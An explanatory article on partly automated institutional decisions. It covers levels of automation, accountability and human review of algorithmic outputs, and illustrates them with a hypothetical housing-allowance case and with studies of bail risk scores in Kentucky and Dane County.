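# Degrees of automation in institutional decisions: how an algorithm's output becomes an action, and who answers for it

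## What it means for an institutional decision to be partly automated

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people and organisations, or to help officials make them. Tax offices, courts, visa services, insurers and welfare agencies use it. The software may be a short list of if/then rules, a statistical model that estimates a risk, or a language model that answers a question about a file. In some institutions it only fetches records for an official, who makes the decision. In others it works out the result and issues the payment, fine or refusal, and no official looks at the case unless somebody complains. Most arrangements fall between these two and are partly automated, which means that software does some of the work that leads from a person's file to an action and people do the rest.

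Outsiders can't easily tell how much the human part of a decision matters. An official who signs every decision may never change one, while an official who sees only one case in fifty may reverse half of those. The official's influence usually depends on practical details such as what the screen shows, how long the official may spend on a case, and what happens if nobody reviews it.

### One application, from form to payment

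In a hypothetical case, Mrs Dunn applies online to her city for a housing allowance, which is open to households with an income below €2,400 a month. She enters her rent and her income of €1,900, and uploads her latest payslip. A program then fetches her wages from the tax authority's database. The latest figure is €2,900 for February, because her employer paid her €1,000 in arrears that month. The program treats this as her normal income and proposes a refusal because it exceeds the limit. A second program estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely an application is to contain a false statement. It gives hers 71 because her declared income does not match the income on record.

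The proposed refusal and the score are both *outputs*. An output is whatever the software produces about a case, whether a score, a category, a recommendation or an order. Neither has affected Mrs Dunn yet. The city's managers chose the rules that determine what happens next. If an application scores below 70, the proposed result takes effect the same night without going to staff. If it scores 70 or more, it goes to a benefits officer. Seventy is the *threshold*, the score at which the office treats a case differently.

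The officer opens the file. His screen shows the proposed refusal and the score, but the payslip is in an attachment two clicks away. He has forty files to finish that day, which gives him about twelve minutes for each. He can accept the refusal by pressing a button. To replace it with a different result (an *override*), he has to write a justification and get his supervisor's signature. If he does nothing for ten working days, the refusal takes effect automatically. Refusal is therefore the *default*, the result if no person intervenes.

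He may open the payslip, see the word "arrears", and still accept the refusal because he assumes the computer allowed for it. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers have run experiments with human reviewers to find out how strong it is. He may be on leave, in which case the default applies. Or he may override the refusal, after which the supervisor signs, the software adds Mrs Dunn to Friday's payment file and the bank credits her account. The algorithm's output is the same in all three cases, but the rest of the *socio-technical configuration* differs. This term means the arrangement of software, staff, rules, incentives and records that together produce a decision.

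With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, decisions take effect unless a person supervising them steps in. Mrs Dunn's officer is on the loop because of the ten-day rule, and the city could put him in the loop by abolishing that rule. This would protect her from a refusal that nobody had read, but she could still be left waiting, since nothing would happen until the officer approved a decision. For an applicant with rent to pay, waiting has much the same effect as a refusal.

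### Levels and stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from outside public administration. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and the arms and sensors on them. It sets out ten levels of automation, from a human operator on the surface steering every movement of the arm to a computer doing the whole job. The table paraphrases these levels and applies them to the housing office.

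| Level | Division of work | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The officer works from paper |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | The screen lists every possible award and ground for refusal |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | The screen lists the two that seem to fit |
| 4 | The computer recommends one | The screen shows "refuse" |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The letter goes out when the officer presses "accept" |
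| 6 | The computer gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes out after ten days unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out and appears on the officer's daily list |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | The officer can look the case up |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for that | The officer learns only of the cases that the program flags |
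| 10 | The computer acts and leaves the person out | No officer ever sees the case |

At level 5 the human is in the loop, and at level 6 the human is on the loop. The scale is useful for such comparisons, and people have applied it to far more than underwater robotic arms. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

Its weakness is that it has only one dimension, on which more automation always means less human control, and it mostly covers the moment of choice. Much has already happened in Mrs Dunn's case by then. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage a little or a lot, independently of the others. The *degree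 of automation* of a decision process is how much of each stage software carries out.

Compare two offices, both of which could truthfully tell a newspaper that they keep a human in the loop.

| Stage | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Software fetches the wage record; the officer reads the payslip and telephones if something looks odd | Software fetches the wage record |
| Analysing | The officer works out the normal monthly income | Software takes the latest month |
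| Choosing | The officer decides | Software proposes; the officer presses "accept" or asks for an override |
| Acting | The officer writes the letter or orders the payment | Software sends the letter or the payment |

In Office A, Mrs Dunn's arrears come to light in the ordinary course of the work. In Office B, the officer finds them only if he looks for a mistake in the analysis, which he has no particular reason to suspect because he becomes involved only at the choice. The label "partly automated" covers both offices but omits the stage at which the officer becomes involved, which decides her case. The distinction also matters to lawyers, because some statutes apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

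Parasuraman and colleagues also insisted that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They judged a design mainly by how it affected the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people left in the system, and secondarily by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. An officer in Office B who has not calculated an income for three years is probably worse than he used to be at spotting a bad calculation, which the office will by then depend on him to do.

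More recent writers make similar distinctions in different terms. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates evaluating a case against a criterion from judging which grounds matter, and both from authorisation, the step at which someone with the right to commit the organisation finds the grounds sufficient. He notes that a policy can authorise actions in advance, so nobody needs to authorise them at the time. The rule for scores below 70 is such a policy. Managers decided what would happen to those applicants when they set the rule months earlier, without considering any particular applicant or seeing a payslip.

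### From officials who judge to systems that decide

Institutions tend to adopt an arrangement like Office B's gradually. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced the process in two Dutch agencies, and its three types of organisation are still useful. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens in person and have ample room for judgement. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through a computer whose templates and decision trees settle much of the case. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it, or answer questions and objections.

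Student grants went through all three. Officials of the old State Student Grants Department had great freedom to decide whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But to automate one step, an agency has to standardise the steps before it. Printed decisions require fixed categories, which require a fixed method of assessment, which requires a fixed set of facts. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided.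 A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Later the students entered the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear.

The handling of speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer stopped the car and might let the driver off with a warning; a prosecutor and then a judge could review the circumstances. Under the new system a camera recorded the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computer generated and sent the fine. If the driver appealed, a prosecutor became the first person to consider the case. The new law also limited the prosecutor's powers. For example, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine when a driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing.

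The three types describe the daily work of an agency's staff, and they fit the four stages only loosely. Bovens and Zouridis classify the student grant agency after 1986 as screen-level, with "partial" human involvement in individual cases. But the people involved were typists who gathered information, while software did the analysing, choosing and acting, so the label "screen-level" gives little indication of whether a human judged the application.

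Automation brought gains as well as losses. The computer took no account of who came by car, which a clerk could see from the window, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. Discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who had to turn the wording of a statute into an algorithm and settle what its vague terms meant for every case. They built one reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the grant system, and an administrative court later rejected it. Such an error affects every case the system decides, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only the cases he handles.

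Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed law, preferably law with an if/then structure. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Statistical models and language models have since weakened that restriction, because they can produce an output even where the law supplies no formula.

Agencies can also choose the order in which people and software work. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) describes three structures. The first is full delegation, where people hand the decision to the software. The second is a sequence, where either software filters the options and a person chooses, or a person filters and software chooses. The third is aggregation, where both judge the case and a rule combines the results.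 According to the paper, the right structure depends on how precisely the options can be specified, how many there are, how quickly the decision must be made, whether anyone needs to interpret the reasoning, and whether the same case must always give the same result.

Mrs Dunn's city uses a sequence in which the software goes first, so the officer sees "refuse" before anything else. Under aggregation, he would assess the application without seeing the software's answer, and a second officer could settle disagreements between him and the software. This takes more staff time and helps only to the extent that the two judgements are independent. Adding more software is a poor substitute, because in a test Hill cites, nine leading language models used as judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

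### What connects an output to an action

How the model's output affects Mrs Dunn's bank account depends on a number of choices that are unrelated to how good the model is. Seven of them come up often in real institutions.

- The default. A proposed refusal that lapses after ten days unless an officer confirms it is a different policy from one that takes effect after ten days, though the software is the same.
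- The threshold. At 70 Mrs Dunn gets an officer. At 75 she gets a letter in the morning.
- The right of override: who has it, for which results, and with whose signature. Some staff can correct the data that go into a calculation and have no power over what comes out.
- The duty to give reasons. If the officer must justify an override and need not justify an acceptance, agreeing with the software is always less work.
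- Time. Twelve minutes may be enough to read a payslip and is not enough to telephone an employer.
- The information on the screen. The officer might see the February figure alone, or twelve months of wages side by side, in which case the arrears are obvious.
- Incentives. If an override takes half an hour, it uses up the time for two and a half files, and a manager who counts closed files will notice.

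These choices determine who controls decisions in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on information, so a manager who has the right to decide but knows little will mostly approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and how the organisation measures performance among the factors that determine how much real authority the subordinate has. Their theory is about people, but it applies fairly well to the housing office, where the officer has formal authority but is overloaded and receives information that has already been processed. Real authority over most refusals then lies with whoever decided that the latest month counts as normal income. Hill makes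 the related point that thresholds, and the rules for sending exceptions to staff, can shift decision rights in practice without changing the organisation chart.

### How much a reviewer can be expected to catch

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let $N$ be the number of outputs and $e$ the share of them that are wrong. A reviewer looks at every one. Let $d$ be the chance that the reviewer notices a wrong output, $c$ the chance that a noticed error leads to a change, and $f$ the chance that the reviewer changes a correct output into a wrong one. Out of $Ne$ wrong outputs, review corrects a share $dc$ and leaves the rest. Out of $N(1-e)$ correct outputs, it spoils a share $f$. The expected number of wrong actions is therefore

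$$N\left[e(1-dc) + (1-e)f\right]$$

In an illustrative case (the figures come from no real agency), a city processes 10,000 applications, 5% of the algorithm's outputs are wrong, and reviewers notice 40% of the errors but wrongly change 1% of the correct results. Without review, there are 500 wrong actions. If half of the noticed errors lead to a change, so that $c = 0.5$, then 400 errors survive and the reviewers add 95 of their own, for a total of 495. Reviewing all 10,000 files has reduced the number of wrong actions by only five. If every noticed error leads to a change, the total falls to 395. The reviewers notice the same share of errors in both cases, but in the second they can act on what they see more easily, which depends on the signatures and justifications a change requires and on the targets reviewers have to meet.

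Review does more good than harm only when $dc$ exceeds $(1-e)f/e$. With the figures above, that ratio is 0.19, so $c$ must be at least 0.475 for review not to make the city's results worse. At $c = 0$ the total is 595, well above the figure for no review. The ratio depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. If 20% of outputs are wrong, it drops to 0.04 and almost any review is worth having. If only 1% are wrong, it rises to 0.99, and a reviewer who spoils one correct result in a hundred would have to catch and correct practically every error to avoid making things worse. Human review therefore helps most when the software makes many errors, and an agency whose software makes few needs either very careful reviewers or very few of them.

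A threshold can reduce the number of cases officers review. Suppose the city uses a score to send only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases to officers, and those cases contain 300 of the 500 errors. With $d = 0.4$ and $c = 0.5$ as before, 240 of the 300 errors remain, officers introduce 17 new ones, and the 200 errors in the unreviewed cases also remain. The total is 457, compared with 495 when officers review every case. If reviewing fewer cases lets officers look more carefully and notice 80% of the errors in them, the total falls to 397. These gains depend on the score selecting cases that are likely to contain errors. A score that picks out likely fraud, like the one in Mrs Dunn's city, may be of little use for finding people whom the software has wrongly refused.

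The formula gives every mistake the same weight, although a family that loses its rent money is worse off than a city that overpays by a few euros. It counts any change to a wrong output as a correction, even though the new output may be wrong too. It also measures only errors, but an applicant may have a claim to explain herself to someone whether or not that reduces errors.

### Who answers for the result

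*Accountability* has a narrower meaning here than in everyday political speech. Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, and they need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anybody may still report to a parliament that can. Publishing information is not enough to meet the definition. A city that puts the code of its income program on a website has been transparent, but Bovens would not call the city accountable for it unless a particular body has the task of examining the code and demanding an explanation.

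By this test, the housing office is only partly accountable. The officer answers to his supervisor, mainly for the number of files he closes. The city answers to the tribunal that hears Mrs Dunn's appeal, and the tribunal can order it to pay her. Neither arrangement necessarily requires anyone to explain the rule about the latest month. If the tribunal only corrects her award, the next applicant with arrears gets the same refusal, and most applicants do not appeal.

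In *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*, Besio, Fedtke and colleagues (2025) use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between responsibility, which means absorbing the uncertainty in a decision so that others can proceed, and accountability for errors. An algorithm can absorb uncertainty by producing a score that the officer can act on. But nobody can hold the algorithm accountable when the score is wrong, and the people involved can each point to someone else's part in the result.

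Blame may then fall on the nearest human operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving complex automated systems, along with the press coverage of them. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A note on her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the operator's expense.

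The term could apply to Mrs Dunn's officer, since his name is on the refusal, but that depends on what he could see and do. If the payslip never reached his screen, or he had no power to change the result, the city would be blaming him for a decision that other people had made. If he had the payslip open, time to read it and a workable right to override the result, and still pressed "accept", then a fair share of the blame is his.

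## Bail risk scores in American courts, and experiments with human reviewers

In the housing office, an officer had to write a justification and get a signature to overrule the software, but an American judge deciding on bail faces hardly any such obstacle. The risk score is formally only advice, and in some courts a judge can set it aside by saying two words over the phone. If the scores still change decisions, signatures and deadlines can't be the reason.

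Bail sets the terms on which a person leaves jail between arrest and trial. The judge may let the defendant go on a promise to return to court or set money bail, a sum the defendant has to deposit first. People who can't pay stay in jail. The legal aim is the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe, so the judge has to make a forecast, usually within minutes. A *pretrial risk score* makes the same forecast by estimating how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Researchers call either event misconduct.

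Hopes for these scores rest partly on estimates of what an algorithm could achieve without a judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) cites a 2018 estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that courts could cut jail populations by 42%, with no change in crime, if they delegated bail decisions to a predictive algorithm. Courts have mostly given the forecast to a judge instead, with much smaller effects. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre 2026), a review of the research, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

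### How a score reaches a judge

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. The version in use from March 2011 to mid-2013 was a checklist. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviewed the defendant in jail and added points for each "yes" to questions on matters such as missed court dates, pending cases and the seriousness of the charge. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the officer telephoned a judge, described the alleged offence and could mention the risk level, but did not give the numerical score. The judge then decided in a few minutes.

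Kentucky now uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool whose development the foundation Arnold Ventures funded. More than 40 counties have adopted it. The PSA uses nine factors, mostly criminal history, and age is the only demographic one. It scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Its designers derived the factors' weights from 750,000 past cases.

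Both tools rank people by risk, but someone still has to choose how much risk justifies money bail. Albright therefore separates a *prediction* ("this defendant is moderate risk") from a *recommendation* ("do not set money bail"). Courts often introduce the two together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart, but Kentucky introduced them at different times.

### Kentucky moves from advice to release without a judge

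From 8 June 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 required the officer to report the risk level in the telephone call. Reporting it had been optional. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but Albright reports that "flight risk" was enough.

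The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had released only 32% of all defendants without money bail before the law. Albright calculates that a threshold set to match existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4, but the legislature set it at 14. The checklist and its predictions stayed the same, so the push towards leniency came entirely from the legislature's choice of threshold.

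Judges partly followed the reform at first, then began returning to their earlier practice. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported her finding that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The share of defendants who were released before trial by any route rose only slightly even at first, presumably because many people who used to face money bail had managed to pay it.

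Similarly, after a large Texas county introduced risk scores overnight, bonds without money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. County or state averages can also hide much disagreement among judges. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia and found that some judges followed the scores closely and others hardly at all.

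Kentucky's Supreme Court then went further, allowing pretrial staff from 2015 to release certain defendants themselves. In 2017 it made this compulsory for most misdemeanours and left it optional for many low-level felonies. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy notes that the option for felonies went unused. Arnold Ventures' *Emptier jails and quicker release* quotes Kentucky's pretrial chief, Tara Blair, as saying that under the compulsory part staff did the assessment and, depending on charge and score, were "able to release without contacting a judge".

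In April 2020, after the pandemic had made crowded jails dangerous, the court widened the rule. Staff now had to release people arrested for nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours or Class D felonies, the least serious felonies, unless the tool rated them a high risk for new crime (Kentucky Court of Justice, *Supreme Court amends emergency release schedule*, 2020). In August 2021, the court narrowed the rule by excluding defendants at high risk of missing court (Kentucky Court of Justice, *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule*, 2021).

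| Stage in Kentucky | What the score does | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2011 | The officer may mention the risk level | A judge |
| From June 2011 | The officer must report it, and the law recommends no money bail at low or moderate risk | A judge, who gives a reason for departing from the recommendation |
| From 2017 | Together with the charge, it determines who qualifies for release without a judge | The Supreme Court's criteria for those who qualify, a judge for the rest |

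*Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes the current routine. One employee enters the charges and interviews the defendant, and another looks up the criminal record and calculates the PSA scores. If the defendant meets the court's criteria, staff must release him. If not, they call a judge, who receives the citation, the criminal history and a report with the scores and a recommendation. When staff can't reach a judge within 24 hours, they flag the file and try again at the next available time.

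Under the 2011 law, a defendant with a low score waited in jail for a judge to act, and the judge could still set money bail. Under the release protocol, the same defendant goes home unless he fails one of the criteria. Very little of this requires advanced software. People still collect the records and carry out the release, but no one decides the individual case, because the Supreme Court made that choice beforehand when it wrote the criteria. The court could also change the result for the whole state with a single order, as it did in 2020 and 2021, whereas the legislature's recommendation took effect only if each judge agreed on each call.

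Accountability shifts to whoever makes the choice. A judge who frees someone can expect questions if that person commits a crime. A pretrial specialist who applies the criteria correctly has made no choice that anyone could reasonably ask him to defend, and a complaint about the criteria would have to go to the court that wrote them.

### What a recommendation adds to the information

Albright's explanation for the judges' behaviour in 2011 is that the recommendation gave them cover. Her model looks at bail from the judge's side. Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant commits misconduct if released without money bail, and $M$ the cost to the judge when this happens. Let $q$ be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and $D$ the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge sets money bail when $pM$ is greater than $qD$, which is the same as

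$$p > \frac{qD}{M}$$

In the model, a judge's reputation suffers more from wrongly releasing a defendant than from wrongly jailing one. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. $M$ is therefore large, and the judge tolerates little risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $q$ is 0.5, $D$ is 1 and $M$ is 5. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the legislature recommends release, the judge can point to the law when a release goes wrong, so $M$ falls to, say, 2.5 and the cut-off rises to 20%. The judge now releases everyone with a risk between 10% and 20% without money bail, despite having no new information about them.

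Kentucky's House Bill 463 allows a test of whether a recommendation works only by conveying information. Judges already had access to the risk levels, so if that were true, the law's recommendation should have changed nothing. Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%.

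She also compared defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk, with scores around 13 and 14. Before the law, those just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it, because they had a lower risk label and because fewer of them had prior felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The 6.2-point increase is her first estimate of what the recommendation added.

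The law also made officers report the risk level, which some judges may not have heard before. To estimate how many, Albright used the other boundary, between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation, so only the label could matter. The label produced a gap of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the rest, she puts the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the boundary where the recommendation changed got release without money bail, so this is an increase of 30–40% in marginal cases.

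A simpler check supports the same conclusion. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that defendants with only a misdemeanour charge and no risk points are low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

There is strong evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that they do so by shielding judges from blame. Albright's direct support for this explanation is anecdotal. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail, against the risk assessment, killed people. Other explanations would also fit the Kentucky figures. Judges may have felt that they should respect the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason only if they departed from the recommendation, which is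 a small burden but not a negligible one in a call that lasts a few minutes. Other parts of House Bill 463, which had about 110 sections, may also have contributed. Albright excluded offences for which the police had to stop making arrests, but she had less than three months of data from before the law. Her data also end in mid-2013, well before the date at which Stevenson found most of the effect gone.

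Elections offer better evidence on the motive. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before competitive partisan elections, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright's model would predict this pattern, because an approaching election makes a visible mistake more damaging to a judge but does not change the information in the score.

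Recommendations also seem to affect release decisions in immigration detention. Albright cites work by Hausman, who found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. But the agency changed the predictions at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the removal of recommendations alone.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

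Kentucky changed its rules for everyone at once, whereas Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, ran an experiment. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, a random half of first appearance hearings included the PSA. A court commissioner, whom some of the research calls the judge, chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which is release on a promise to return. A formula combined the PSA scores with local policy to recommend one or the other, and the commissioner was free to disagree.

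PBS Wisconsin followed one such hearing in May 2018. The defendant faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, thought it a "close call" and followed the recommendation of a signature bond. Two months later the man came to court with his family, having committed no new offences, but in October he broke the promise he had made under the bond. The case would have looked like a success for the PSA in August, which is one reason to evaluate the tool by randomising hundreds of cases instead.

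*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Some of the totals below are sums of the paper's figures.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
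| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge still rejected the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, usually because it was harsher than the judge's own decision. The PSA changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, but the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

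Whether these were better decisions is harder to say, because of what statisticians call the *selective labels problem*. If a judge demands cash, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation gets round part of this. Let $g$ be the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond. It consists of $r$, those who rightly receive one, and $w$, those whom the judge wrongly asks for cash. Only $r$ is observable. But chance decided which cases came with the PSA, so $g$ is the same in both groups apart from sampling error, and therefore

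$$w_{\text{with}} - w_{\text{without}} = r_{\text{without}} - r_{\text{with}}$$

Each additional correct release means one fewer unnecessary demand for cash bail. Researchers can therefore compare the judge's error rates with and without the PSA, even though they can't calculate either rate separately.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime. They then asked how the PSA would have done if its recommendation had taken effect without a judge. The trial had no such group, so they could only calculate the range in which the answer must lie. Within that range, the PSA alone did worse than the judge, chiefly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. This excess was especially large for non-white defendants.

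This result depends on how one weighs each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the PSA only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a missed date. For violent crime the threshold is 0.35, so the data favour the judge even if a violent crime after release is nearly three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive. The data did not favour the PSA at any weighting between 0.01 and 100.

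The same method can assess a system that nobody used in court. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, and asked for a yes or no on cash bail. The model was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary bail. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and Llama 3 had none of the information the judge learnt at the hearing. But it shows that replacing a points formula with a language model doesn't by itself improve decisions if the inputs stay the same.

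Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, in January 2024. They found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. They found no significant change in the share of defendants who committed a new offence (28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other group), or in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

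Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons, which they call their best guesses. The PSA may have been poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail itself may also have made little difference to what defendants did. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but behave if they had to put up cash, and that the other 95% would do the same thing either way. If that is right, even a perfect forecast would have improved very little. The small effect of bail would also weaken the earlier comparison of error rates, which counts demanding cash from a future offender as correct even if the offence happens anyway.

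Before these results were available, Dane County announced that it would supply the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* confirms that commissioners may still use the PSA but need not follow it.

### Are the overrides any good?

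*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined cases in which bail judges overrode an algorithm. Unlike the Dane County judge, 90% of these judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events.

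The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different courts and tools and count different mistakes. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues measure misconduct among the people whom judges release. The Dane County study also counts unnecessary cash bail as an error, and the PSA did badly on that measure. A cautious judge can therefore do well on the first study's measure but poorly on the second's.

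The 10% may be the most useful finding for an institution. The average over all reviewers suggests that the right to override does harm, but the spread suggests that it does harm when most reviewers use it and good when a few do. A court could therefore gain more by finding out which judges override well than by making overrides easier or harder for everyone. To do that, the court would need a record of overrides and their outcomes, and the Kentucky court data that Albright used don't even include what the officer told the judge on the telephone.

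### Reviewers in controlled experiments

Experimenters can give randomly chosen groups the same file and change only the advice, which is rarely possible in a working court. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used this approach in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it agrees with a stereotype about the person concerned.

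Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, those who got the algorithm's advice were no more likely to follow it than those who got the expert's. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. Its participants showed selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, but the source of the advice again made no significant difference. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

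The third result may partly reflect the experiment's timing. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suspect that the scandal had made officials unusually alert to discrimination. The experiment also measures only whether people defer *more* to a machine than to an expert, so a group that deferred heavily to both would show no automation bias. The findings are therefore compatible with real offices in which staff accept nearly every recommendation, such as the Spanish police, who keep the risk tool's rating in about 95% of cases. The participants also didn't face the pressure of a heavy caseload.

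The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers stop discrimination when the advice itself discriminates. Its study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), involved about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a fair system and others from a discriminatory one, and they were equally likely to follow either. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on human oversight to keep a biased system in check, but perhaps not surprising. Discrimination shows up as a pattern across many cases, so even a conscientious reviewer who sees one plausible rejection at a time has little chance of noticing it. An auditor who can see all the results together would probably do better.

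Accuracy has a longer experimental record. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it, while adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better. Dane County doesn't quite fit this pattern, since the judge there was better than the PSA and gained nothing from it, but a tool that barely separates high risk from low has little to contribute.

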